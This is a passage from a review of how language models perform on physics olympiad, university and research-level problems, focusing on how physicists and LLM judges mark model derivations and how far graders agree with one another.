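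Zhao and colleagues conclude that physics answers fail less in local algebra than in keeping the whole physical picture consistent. GPT-4o's unused value for gravity on Mars, from a different exam with different markers, fits that description. But these are examples, and we can't tell from the archive how common such failures are, because the medallists did not label errors by type and more than half of the physics marks have no comment. In chemistry, the medallists mostly complained about wrong molecular structures.

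The models only write text, but the medallists sometimes gave GPT-5 credit for a required figure if it described the figure unambiguously in words.

Two teams have marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The medallists gave it 24.1, while Qiu and colleagues' graders gave it an average of 21.4 over five runs, with a standard deviation of only 1.1. Some of the gap could come from chance in a single run, differences between the graders, or how the teams presented the exam. Zhao and colleagues convert figures into text descriptions that medallists have checked, which may make graphs easier for a model to interpret. Nobody has had both sets of graders mark the same solutions, so the causes can't be separated.

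The teams also use different standards for gold. Qiu and colleagues give 19.4 as the lowest theory score of any gold medallist, and Yu and colleagues use a cutoff of 19.7. Zhao and colleagues compare their models with a gold reference of 23.4, which can't be a minimum because it is higher than the median gold medallist's score. GPT-5's score of 21.8 meets the first two standards but not the third.

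Zhao and colleagues could confirm a release date before the exam for only one of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also give scores for fourteen newer models on IPhO 2025 and the July 2026 theory exam, but an LLM judge, not the medallists, marked those answers.

### An agent with full marks

Huang's agent scored 30 out of 30 on the 2025 theory exam in each of five runs. The best student scored 29.2, according to Yu and colleagues. The agent runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google released in February 2026, and works mainly by writing several drafts and merging them.

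For each part of Problem 2, the model writes four drafts independently. It then receives two of them together, with instructions to find any errors and construct a correct solution. It does the same with the other two drafts, then merges the two resulting solutions into one. The agent adds this final solution to the conversation history and moves on to the next part. Huang argues that this works because it is easier to tell which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than to tell whether a single solution is wrong.

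Problems 1 and 3 had only two drafts per part, but they required measurements from figures. To take these measurements, the model could write a short program to find distances in the image. The agent took every measurement three times and used the median, in case the program picked out the wrong object.

The drafts for Cox's timepiece show what the merging had to correct. In part C.2, the contestant has to find the tension force on a mass after a small displacement $X$. The correct result is

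$$T \simeq \frac{4S_bS_c}{S_b+S_c}\,\rho g X$$

where $S_b$ and $S_c$ are areas in the apparatus and $\rho$ is the density of the liquid. The force points in the same direction as the displacement, so it pushes the mass further from the centre. In 5 of the 20 drafts, from five runs with four drafts each, the formula had an extra minus sign. That turns an unstable system into a stable one, in which the force pulls the mass back like a spring.

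Part C.3 begins by copying the result of C.2. Every draft of C.3 started from the correct formula, since the merged solutions to C.2 were all right. Again 5 of the 20 drafts were wrong, and in each the model added the minus sign while copying. Huang suspects that it does this because its training included so many problems with spring-like forces. Whenever two drafts with opposite signs were merged, the merged solution had the correct sign.

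A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on merging. Suppose that each draft gets the sign wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the others, and that a merge goes wrong only when all the drafts are wrong. With $n$ drafts for each part, the chance of getting both parts right is

$$P=\left(1-\left(\tfrac14\right)^n\right)^2$$

That is 56% for one draft, 88% for two and 99% for four. Huang guessed, without testing it, that a version with two drafts would get full marks on Problem 2 about 90% of the time, which is close to the formula's 88%. The model on its own would therefore often lose points on this problem. Merging can't fix an error that every draft makes, and Huang accepts that no arrangement of drafts would help a model that misunderstands the physical principle.

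The model may have seen the problems during training. The exam took place in July 2025, seven months before Google released the model. Google says the model's knowledge ends in January 2025, but Huang doesn't find this reassuring. Such a date usually refers to the first stage of training, on a huge collection of text, and developers can add newer problems in the second stage, when they train the model to reason. The sign errors are weak evidence against plain memorisation, because a model that had memorised the official solution would be unlikely to get a main result wrong in a quarter of its drafts. Exposure to the solutions could still have helped in other ways.

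Huang, the paper's only author, marked his own system's solutions. He also corrected errors in the exam and its marking scheme before testing his agent on it, so his agent and Physics Supernova were not tested on quite the same exam. He called his decisions about skipped steps "a bit subjective". This would matter little for most scores, but a claim of full marks fails if a second marker deducts a tenth of a point. All fifteen solutions are public, so other physicists can check them.

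### Four years of the astronomy olympiad

*Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (Carrit Delgado Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics exams from 2022 to 2025. Each model attempted 49 theory problems and 8 data analysis problems once, for a total of 285 solutions.

Two of the paper's authors, Lucas Carrit Delgado Pinheiro and Bruno Caixeta Piazza, marked all the model answers. Both had competed in this olympiad, led national teams and sat on its academic committee. They marked independently with the official rubrics, compared every score and discussed the differences until they agreed.

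The physicists carried numerical errors forward and gave full credit for correct methods that differed from the official one. They gave an answer half its points if it had an unreasonable number of significant figures. If a model's plotting code failed to run, they accepted a description of the plot, since students draw their plots by hand.

These are the average scores in per cent. The two middle columns split the theory problems into those that need geometry or spatial reasoning and those that don't.

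| Model | Theory | Geometric problems | Other theory problems | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 78.6 | 91.3 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 76.1 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.5 | 64.2 | 89.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.7 | 52.8 | 77.1 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 70.3 | 47.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would each have ranked first or second among the students in every year's theory exam. The ranks are more informative than the medals. A gold medal in this olympiad requires 160% of the median score, and the median on the 2025 theory exam was only 19.6%, so 31.3% was enough for gold. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost twice that but ranked tenth.

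All five models did worse on the geometric problems. Astronomers work out positions in the sky with spherical trigonometry, which has different rules from trigonometry on a flat page, and GPT-5 wrote equations that break those rules. The models also confused the tropical year, which follows the seasons, with the sidereal year, which follows the stars and is about 20 minutes longer. On the 2024 exam, where geometric problems carried most of the points, GPT-5's theory score fell to 67.5%. Most of these problems described the geometry clearly in words, so poor reading of pictures can't be the whole explanation.

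The graders also sorted the lost points by cause. In the theory exams, conceptual and geometric errors together accounted for 60–70% of the lost points, and calculation errors for few. Because the graders marked every solution in full, this breakdown includes points lost in solutions with correct final answers, unlike Xu and colleagues' sample of wrong answers. The breakdown doesn't show how many such solutions there were. One category was missing derivations, where a model gave a final expression without the steps leading to it, as o1-preview had done with the rocket.

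In data analysis, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost most of their points by misreading plots and images, while the three weaker models lost most of theirs by drawing plots badly. Calculation errors also lost the models more points than in other problems, because data analysis involves long tables and the rubrics give many points for working through them.

The 2025 exam took place in August, five months after the latest training cutoff of the five models. Their scores on it were close to their four-year averages, which suggests that having seen the older exams had not helped them much. On the 2025 theory exam, GPT-5 scored slightly above its average and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly below.

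### A near-perfect score with no named marker

Jian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LOCA-R*, report a score of 313 out of 320 on the theory exam of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad. The best student got 273 out of 400 for theory and experiment together. The researchers wrote a detailed step-by-step scoring scheme with guidance from the committee that set the exam, and applied it to every system they tested. They don't say in their account of the scoring whether people or a language model did the marking, so the result can't count as expert grading.

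LOCA-R also uses step-level grading to solve the problems. A model first writes a solution and splits it into small steps, each consisting of a principle and the derivation that applies it. Reviewing models then check the steps one at a time, assuming that all earlier steps are correct. Examiners do something similar when they carry an error forward. The system collects all the objections, rewrites the solution and repeats the review. A solution passes only if every step passes.

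With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31 points more than the 282 it got in a single attempt. OpenAI's o3 gained 48 points and GPT-5 gained 11. Jian and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to checking each step separately.

The single-attempt score is hard to reconcile with another team's. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same exam to the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for each full solution in one go, their LLM judge awarded only 242.4 points. When the model answered one part at a time, it got 302.1. The 40-point gap between the two teams' single attempts more likely comes from how they prepared the exam and marked the answers than from the newer model being worse at these problems.

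## What do physicists find in model solutions to undergraduate and graduate problems?

When Yu and colleagues graded models on olympiad papers, they could use official marking schemes to identify the steps that earn credit. Collections of university problems usually come with worked solutions instead, which show one route to the answer but not how many points each step is worth or which steps a solver may skip. University derivations are also often longer, and solvers have more choice of method and notation, so physicists who grade them must rely more on their own judgment.

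### Worked solutions, methods and conventions

A worked solution can be faulty even when its answer is right. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,034 problems from doctoral qualifying exams, with worked solutions written by seven annotators trained in physics. For a revised version in 2026, language-model agents solved the problems again and audited the solutions. They corrected the reference answer for 245 problems. For another 264, about a quarter of the benchmark, they kept the answer but flagged and corrected the worked solution. Some of these corrections may have been minor, but a grader who relies on a faulty solution could mark a sound step wrong.

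A model may also use a valid method that isn't in the worked solution, and markers then have to recognise that it is valid. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tests models as graders of students' exam answers. It includes an instruction to credit an alternative method only if it is "clearly correct".

Even two solvers who use the same method can write different equations. One problem in *PHYSICS* is about a capacitor made of two concentric metal spheres, with radii $a$ and $b$ and charges $Q$ and $-Q$. Two insulators with permittivities $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ each fill half of the gap. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the field $E$ is the same in both. In SI units, Gauss's law and the resulting capacitance are

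$$2\pi(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)\,r^2E=Q, \qquad C=\frac{2\pi(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)\,ab}{b-a}$$

In Gaussian units, which some textbooks still use, they are

$$2\pi(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)\,r^2E=4\pi Q, \qquad C=\frac{(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)\,ab}{2(b-a)}$$

Both derivations are valid, but a grader who compared them line by line would find a mismatched factor of $4\pi$. The benchmark's LLM judge has instructions to accept the Gaussian answer only if the solver states the convention.

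Models also make real errors by ignoring the conventions in a problem. One problem in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* is to calculate a particle's anomalous magnetic moment, a small quantum correction to its magnetism. Part of the correction comes from a heavy second particle, and the problem defines the coupling between the two with an extra factor of $1/\sqrt2$. A model recalled the published result without accounting for this factor. That part of the correction is proportional to the square of the coupling, so the model's expression for it is twice as large as it should be.

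Some automatic checks ignore parts of the answer to allow for differences in convention. The program that checks numerical answers in *UGPhysics* compares the digits to within 1% but ignores the power of ten. This lets it accept 55 ms when the reference is 0.055 s, but it would also accept 0.55 s, which is wrong by a factor of ten. It also removes physical constants from formulas before comparing them, because physicists often leave constants out, so a solver who loses a Planck constant by mistake can still get full credit.

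Benchmark builders avoid some of these difficulties by leaving out questions about the derivation. *UGPhysics* has no questions that ask for proofs or explanations. For the revised *PHYSICS*, the researchers deleted 752 of 3,482 subquestions because they asked for a proof, an explanation or a drawing instead of a final result.

### Undergraduate exam questions at University College London

For *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues at University College London had people mark whole solutions. They tested ten models in three rounds and collected 936 solutions.

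The first round, between November 2024 and February 2025, used 30 questions from earlier research at UCL, with an existing rubric. There were ten questions each on classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. As in a typical undergraduate exam, most were calculations and a few asked for an explanation. Each of six models answered every question three times, in a new chat each time. These are the average marks in per cent:

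| Model | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 85.1 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.2 | 87.5 | 74.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.9 | 98.2 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 89.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 99.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 |

Donaldson and colleagues describe the marking but don't give the markers' qualifications. Every solution came from a model, so the markers presumably knew they weren't marking students.

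The markers' rule was to give a solution zero if the model forced the right final value out of flawed steps. But in the first round, they read only the first of the three solutions to each question in full. They scanned the other two for the main steps and results, and went back to mark all three in full only if they found an error in one of them. When scanning, they could have missed an invalid step between two correct results. The published results don't include how many times the markers applied the zero rule.

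One question accounts for much of the gap between electromagnetism and the other subjects. It required working out a circuit's layout from a diagram, and the four older models got only one or two of its 11 marks. They put resistors on the wrong branches and then applied the circuit laws to the wrong circuit. Without this question, o1's score in electromagnetism would have been about 87% instead of 78%. The models may not have had the diagram, because Donaldson and colleagues describe the round as text-only in one place and refer to a provided diagram in another.

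Almost every model got exactly 10 out of 11 on a question about electromagnetic induction. They calculated the magnetic flux correctly but gave the wrong direction for the induced current, an error that doesn't affect the size of the current.

In classical mechanics, the early models consistently used the wrong version of a formula from special relativity. The Lorentz transformation converts the time $t$ and position $x$ of an event for one observer into the values $t'$ and $x'$ for another, who moves at speed $v$. The inverse transformation converts them back. For the time, the two are

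$$t'=\gamma\left(t-\frac{vx}{c^2}\right), \qquad t=\gamma\left(t'+\frac{vx'}{c^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. The question required the inverse, but the models used the standard form, with the minus sign. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that they did so because the standard form is much more common in physics texts.

This error doesn't always change the answer. In a constructed example, an unstable particle sits at $x'=0$ in its own frame and decays after time $t'$. The second term is zero, so both versions give a lifetime of $\gamma t'$ in the laboratory.

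### Near-perfect marks in late 2025

In the second round, four newer models answered 18 of the 30 questions, again three times each. The markers read every solution in full and then checked their marks. Out of a possible 483 marks per model, GPT-5.1 lost 5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 9 each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 14.

The electromagnetism scores, now between 94.6% and 98.0%, overstate the improvement because the 18 questions didn't include the circuit question. On the same 18 questions, the best models of January 2025 had already done slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

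Many of the remaining errors in electromagnetism were on two questions. On the one about induction, the models now sometimes got the direction right. On the other, they lost marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, which Donaldson and colleagues blame on the rubric rather than the models' physics. When a model loses so few marks, a criterion like this can lower its score as much as a real error.

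The third round had 15 new questions that nobody could answer without the diagram. Gemini 3.0 Pro got every mark in classical mechanics and electromagnetism and 96.3% in quantum mechanics, while GPT-4o got between 81% and 87% in each subject. In one question, a horizontal force acts on an object on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took the force to be parallel to the slope, which is the more common textbook case.

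Misreading the force in this way can also give an answer close to the correct one. Suppose a question asks for the force that holds a block of mass $m$ still on a frictionless slope at an angle $\theta$. A horizontal force must be $mg\tan\theta$, and a force parallel to the slope must be $mg\sin\theta$. The second is smaller by a factor of $\cos\theta$, so on slopes of up to about 18° it is within the usual 5% tolerance of the first.

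Donaldson and colleagues describe errors through examples like these but don't count them by type, so their marks don't show what share of the errors were conceptual.

### From undergraduate to research problems

The UCL questions stop at undergraduate level, but *TPBench* goes further, with five levels of difficulty. Each problem at the highest level could be a non-trivial step in a published paper. Chung, Gao and colleagues, including physicists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Indiana University, wrote or adapted the problems and the expert solutions.

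Ten models attempted each problem five times, for a total of 2,850 solutions. A program checked the final answers. GPT-4o then graded each whole solution from A to D by comparing it with the expert's, with an A for an excellent solution with few or no errors. The table gives final-answer accuracy for GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the share of o3-mini's solutions that got an A:

| Level | Problems | GPT-4o accuracy | o3-mini accuracy | o3-mini solutions graded A |
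|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy undergraduate | 8 | 75% | 97% | 98% |
| Undergraduate | 13 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Easy graduate | 11 | 25% | 87% | 89% |
| Graduate | 14 | 9% | 57% | 73% |
| Research | 11 | 0% | 15% | 65% |

These accuracies date from early 2025 and are now out of date, but the last column shows a problem with the grading. At research level, o3-mini got 36 As for 55 solutions, although only about 8 had the right final answer, so at least about 28 of the As went to solutions with a wrong answer. Chung and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which assigned the grades, often couldn't determine whether two complicated formulas were equivalent. They also compared its grades with human grading and concluded that it worked reasonably well on undergraduate problems but was unreliable on the two hardest levels.

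These grades can't show how many solutions with correct answers were flawed, either. GPT-4o gave a C or D to 79 such solutions, but some of them may only have left out steps. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the correct answers across the four grades add up to 1,020 but the printed total is 972. Chung and colleagues say that incorrect reasoning led to right answers in a small number of their problems, but they don't give a figure.

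### Faulty algebra or faulty reasoning?

Chung and colleagues also analysed model solutions themselves, knowing that models had written them. They sorted the errors into gaps in background knowledge, algebraic mistakes, logical mistakes and invented rules. They illustrated each kind with examples but didn't count the errors.

One example of an algebraic mistake involves reasoning too. The task is to find the leading real term of an expression when $k$ is small. With $x=ak$, where $a$ is a real constant, the expression is

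$$F=-1+\left(1+ix+\tfrac{59}{15}x^2\right)^5 e^{-ix-\frac{85}{6}x^2}$$

Up to second order, the fifth power is $1+5ix+\tfrac{29}{3}x^2$ and the exponential is $1-ix-\tfrac{44}{3}x^2$. In their product, the coefficient of $x^2$ is

$$\tfrac{29}{3}-\tfrac{44}{3}+5=0$$

so the leading real term is of fourth order, and works out as $\tfrac{793}{180}x^4$. In most attempts, o1 and o3-mini didn't expand the exponential beyond second order, because they assumed that the leading real term had to be proportional to $x^2$. The best attempt went to fourth order but combined the terms incorrectly.

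Only that last attempt clearly failed at algebra. The others failed because the choice of where to stop came too early, which another grader might call a reasoning error. Any reported share of conceptual errors depends on how graders classify such cases.

Other errors are plainly conceptual. One problem asks for the mass of a particle from an expression with three constants:

$$\bar\psi\left(ia\gamma^\mu\partial_\mu-c-\frac{ib}{\sqrt3}\gamma_5\right)\psi$$

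In the textbook case, $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the mass is $c$ (in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1). In this problem, the term with $\gamma_5$ also contributes, and the mass is $\sqrt{c^2+b^2/3}/a$ if $a$ is positive. GPT-4o's solution didn't account for the fact that $c$ alone no longer determines the mass, an error that careful algebra would not have corrected.

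The reasoning models made fewer simple slips than GPT-4o. On graduate and research problems, they often began well but failed when the calculation became long. In one research problem about the early universe, o3-mini and others approximated the curve that describes the universe's expansion with a straight line around one moment, but the calculation depended on a point too far from that moment for the approximation to be good.

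Better tools for algebra didn't solve the problem. The models could expand $F$ correctly by writing and running a short program, but when Chung and colleagues told them to check every step of a solution this way, the checks disrupted the reasoning more often than they caught a mistake. The errors are also hard for people to find. In a long derivation, an expert often has to do the calculation in detail before spotting one.

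### When the question itself is wrong

Other university benchmarks provide less evidence from experts about derivations. In *PHYSICSEVAL*, Siddique, Alam and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score solutions to 1,962 problems on six criteria, including logical consistency and the choice of physical principles. They consulted two school physics teachers and an entrance-exam grader about the weights, and checked a subset by hand, but don't say how large it was. The choice and use of principles counts for a fifth of the total, so a solution with the wrong physics could still get about 80% if it scored well on everything else.

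In *PHYSICS*, an LLM judge grades only the final answers. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, got every part right on 90.4% of the test problems without figures. Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model, chose unsuitable physical models and misread figures, according to an analysis of its wrong answers.

For *UGPhysics*, annotators sorted 100 wrong answers by o1-mini by type of error, but some of these may have been marked wrong only because of defects in the benchmark. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, faculty and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale, each reviewed problems in their own field. From a set of 100 *UGPhysics* questions, they examined the 22 on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In 18 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, in 3 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 1 the model had made an error.

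The proportion was probably much lower for o1-mini, which was marked wrong on half of all the questions, including many that stronger models can solve. If those 100 questions are typical, at least 18% of the benchmark is defective. Even if o1-mini was marked wrong on every defective question, those questions would account for about 36% of its wrong answers. That share would still distort a breakdown of its errors by type.

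GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.1% after the reviewers removed the 18 defective questions, though part of the increase came from a new grading procedure. The reviewers looked only at questions that the model always got wrong, and judged only its final answers. The 92.1% therefore still includes any correct answers that the model reached through flawed solutions.

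## How far do physicists agree with one another?

A model's score depends partly on who marked its derivations. One physicist may take a point off for a gap that another would fill in without comment. To measure this, researchers have two people mark the same solutions independently and compare the marks. Few studies of language models in physics do this, and those that do report agreement with different statistics, so 0.95 in one study and 0.88 in another may not measure the same thing.

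### Ways to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same mark. It works best when graders have few marks to choose from, such as 1, 0.5 and 0 for a step. Two graders of a 10-point problem will often differ by a few tenths, so some researchers count small differences as agreement. Others report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the difference between the marks.

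A correlation measures how closely one grader's marks rise and fall with the other's. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the marks lie on a rising straight line, and Spearman's is 1 when both graders put the solutions in the same order. Suppose grader A gives five solutions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points out of 10, and grader B gives them 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both correlations are 1, but B marks every solution 2 points lower than A, so the MAE is 2 points. With a pass mark of 5, A would pass three solutions and B only two.

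The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take this difference into account. One common version is

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_g+V_e}$$

where $V_s$ is the variance between solutions, $V_g$ the variance between the graders' average marks, and $V_e$ the variance that remains. In the example these are 10, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 0.83. Another version leaves out $V_g$ and gives 1, so an ICC means little unless the researchers say which version they used.

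The ICC also depends on how much the solutions differ in quality. If A had given 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 points, and B had again given two points less each time, the graders would be no further apart than before, but $V_s$ would be only 0.625 and the ICC would fall to 0.24.

*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) includes a real case from physics exams, in which four human raters scored the work of ten students with an ICC of 0.88. The ICC was 0.92 for the seven students whose answers were clearly right or clearly wrong, and 0.28 for the three in the middle. Middling answers may well be harder to mark, because they need partial credit. But their scores also lie close together, which lowers the ICC even if the raters differ by no more points than they do on the other answers. Three students are also too few for a reliable figure.

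Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as valid and invalid. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that the graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two physicists look for invalid steps in 100 solutions with correct answers. Each flags 10 solutions, but only 5 are flagged by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flags, so percentage agreement is 90%. Two people who each flagged 10 solutions at random would agree on 82% on average, so kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.44$. Both physicists would report that 10% of the solutions were flawed, even though they disagree about half of the solutions each of them flagged.

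Physicians showed a similar gap between percent agreement and kappa in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). They agreed on whether five models' answers were correct 84% of the time on average, but their average kappa was 0.61. The gap was widest for two weak models that got fewer than 17% of the answers right, since graders who reject nearly every answer will often agree by chance.

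### Studies with more than one marker

Tschisgale and colleagues give the most informative figures for physics. Their markers, a graduate student and a teacher who are both authors of the paper, independently marked ten solutions to each of the six German olympiad problems. The third column is the MAE as a share of the maximum mark, and the last column converts it to points:

| Problem | Maximum points | MAE | MAE in points |
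|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter on Mars | 10 | 15.2% | 1.52 |
| Rocket launches | 14 | 12.1% | 1.69 |
| Capsizing iceberg | 10 | 6.2% | 0.62 |
| Fall on an exoplanet | 5 | 6.0% | 0.30 |
| Insect hunting (Doppler effect) | 5 | 5.0% | 0.25 |
| Pulling a sled | 4 | 4.5% | 0.18 |

Tschisgale and colleagues consider the differences between the two markers generally not substantial. But on the helicopter problem, the markers differed by an average of 1.5 points out of 10, even though they used the same official scheme. The paper doesn't describe what they disagreed about. On both the helicopter and rocket problems, the models often stated a formula without deriving it, and markers could easily differ over how much credit that deserves.

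The MAE ignores the sign of each difference, so it can't show whether one marker was consistently stricter. Such a bias would barely affect comparisons between GPT-4o and o1-preview, because the same student marked both models' solutions. It could distort the comparison with the olympiad's participants more, because other people had marked their work.

After the two had settled their differences, the student revised the marks, which probably made them more consistent. But Tschisgale and colleagues describe no second round of independent marking, so nobody knows how closely another physicist would match the final marks.

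Xu and colleagues report a much higher figure for their olympiad-level benchmark. Two human experts independently graded 400 model solutions, and their agreement was 0.95. The paper doesn't define this statistic. The same passage gives "agreement rates" for pairs of LLM judges, which suggests that 0.95 means 95% agreement, but that could be agreement on steps or on whole solutions.

If 0.95 is the share of steps to which the experts gave the same grade, a five-step solution would have a 23% chance ($1-0.95^5$) of containing at least one disagreement, assuming disagreements are independent. If 0.95 is instead one minus the MAE of the process scores, the experts' scores for a solution differed by 0.05 on average. A half-grade difference on one step in every second five-step solution would produce that average. If 0.95 is a correlation, one expert could have been consistently stricter without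 lowering it.

High agreement is also easier to reach when many solutions are weak, because two experts will readily agree that a hopeless step deserves 0. In the main test, no model had an average process score above 50 out of 100, and the weakest had 3.7. Xu and colleagues don't say which models wrote the 400 solutions, or whether both experts received the same list of steps. If the experts did, the agreement figure leaves out any disagreement about where one step ends and the next begins.

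For *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built PhoPile, a collection of olympiad problems. Three experienced instructors who regularly train contestants for the International Physics Olympiad independently graded model solutions to the text-only problems, each out of 10 points. Zheng and colleagues averaged the three marks and compared the marks GPT-4 gave with the average, but their account of the grading doesn't compare the instructors with one another.

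An average of 5 can come from three marks of 5 or from marks of 2, 5 and 8. Averaging across three independent markers reduces random error by a factor of about 1.7. But without the separate marks, we can't tell whether GPT-4 was further from the average than a fourth instructor would have been.

The instructors and GPT-4 also used the same rubric, which gives full marks for a correct final answer and counts correct steps only when the answer is wrong or missing. All three could therefore have given 10 points to a solution with an invalid derivation, and we could not infer anything about the derivation from their agreement.

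### When there is only one set of marks

Huang marked all fifteen of his agent's solutions himself and reports no second marker. In *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one physics expert rated the logic of 200 solutions for the PhysLogic benchmark from 1 to 10. The two gold medallists who marked IPhO answers for *ScienceArena* worked together and gave each answer a single joint mark.

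*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, which reports the undergraduate study at University College London, says "a human grader" marked the first round. It doesn't say whether a different person did the checking in the later rounds.

When only one physicist grades the solutions, readers can't tell whether that grader was unusually strict or lenient. If the grader was equally strict with every model, the ranking of the models would probably still hold, but claims that depend on the absolute score, such as a gold medal or full marks, might not.

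The grader may also have been inconsistent, which would lower the correlation between their marks and any other measure. Suppose two experts' ratings correlate at 0.8, and they differ only because each expert makes independent random errors of the same size. Even a program that measured the true quality of every solution perfectly would then correlate with either expert at only $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. One of the automatic measures in PhysLogic had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with its expert, but without a second expert we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.80 and 1 is due to the expert's errors.

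### How much explanation does a step need?

Graders can agree about the physics and still disagree about how much of it the solver has to write down. One such case is problem 5801 of Xu and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-5.2 and a human expert graded the same entropy calculation differently. The two balls, each with mass $m$ and specific heat $c$, start at $T_0$ and $2T_0$ and end at $3T_0/2$. The model applied the formula $\Delta S=mc\ln(T_f/T_i)$ to each ball's initial and final temperatures and added the results:

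$$mc\ln\tfrac32+mc\ln\tfrac34=mc\ln\tfrac98$$

The formula for the ball's entropy change comes from integrating $dQ/T$ along a reversible path, on which the ball's temperature changes in tiny steps and it stays very nearly in equilibrium with whatever heats or cools it. Two balls at very different temperatures don't exchange heat reversibly, but a ball's entropy depends only on its state, so a reversible path between the same two temperatures gives the right change. GPT-5.2 took off half the credit because the solution left this argument out, while the expert thought the formula already contained it.

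Mentioning the reversible path matters because it shows that the solver knows not to apply $dQ/T$ to the actual, irreversible process. When an ideal gas expands freely into a vacuum and doubles its volume, no heat flows, so that mistake would give an entropy change of zero. The correct change is $nR\ln2$, where $n$ is the number of moles and $R$ is the gas constant.

In problem 5801, however, the formula is valid and the result is right, so the expert's grade is easier to defend. The grading scale gives 1 to a correct step and 0.5 to one with a "missing condition", and this step arguably fits both descriptions, so two physicists could easily disagree in the same way. If they recorded errors and missing explanations separately, they could at least agree that the step isn't invalid.

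### What the marking scheme leaves open

Olympiad marking schemes are much more specific than a three-grade scale, but Huang still had to make several decisions of his own. The last column of this table shows how a stricter physicist might have decided:

| Situation | Huang's rule | A stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The solution skips a minor step | No penalty if an expert can easily fill it in | Withhold the points for that step |
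| The method differs greatly from the official one | Full marks if an expert can verify it without filling any gaps | Give credit only for results listed in the scheme |
| The question requires a drawing, but the model can only write text | Full marks if a student could draw the figure unambiguously from the description | Give no marks without a drawing |
| The scheme rewards results that the question didn't ask for | No penalty for leaving them out | Withhold the points |

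Read literally, Huang's rules allow small gaps only in solutions that use the official method, so they are stricter on unfamiliar methods. This is partly reasonable, because a grader who knows the official method can see at once what belongs in a gap, but in an unfamiliar derivation the gap may be where the argument fails. Huang also told the model to write its solutions in as much detail as possible, which made skipped steps much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

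Part D.4 of Problem 1 asks for the orbital speed at every distance $r$ from a mass under MOND, a theory that changes the law of gravity or motion to explain how galaxies rotate. The unrequested results are the limits of that speed as $r\to\infty$ and $r\to0$, which carry 0.2 of the part's 0.9 points. All five of the agent's solutions had the correct speed for every $r$, but some didn't work out the limits.

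A marker who followed the scheme strictly would give a solution without either limit 0.7 points for this part, making the exam total at most 29.8. That would still beat the best student, but it wouldn't be perfect. Huang's rule is reasonable for deciding whether the agent solved the problem as stated, but a comparison with contestants is fair only if their markers were equally lenient. Huang expects that most physics professors wouldn't take marks off any of his agent's solutions, but he hasn't tested this.

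### Faults in the scheme itself

Two graders who follow the same faulty scheme can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Before testing his agent, Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview look for errors in the IPhO 2025 problems and official solutions, then checked its findings himself. He describes three faults and says he found no earlier public mention of any of them. The agent runs on the same model, so an error the model tends to overlook could have survived in the corrected exam.

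One fault is in Problem 1's graph of orbital speed $v$ against distance $r$ from the centre of a galaxy. For a spherical galaxy, the mass inside radius $r$ is

$$M(r)=\frac{v^2r}{G}$$

and it can't decrease as $r$ grows, because that would require negative mass further out. Beyond the peak, the speed can therefore fall no faster than $1/\sqrt r$, but the printed curve does. As an invented example, if the speed were 100 km/s at one distance and 40 km/s at four times that distance, the larger sphere would contain 36% less mass than the smaller one inside it.

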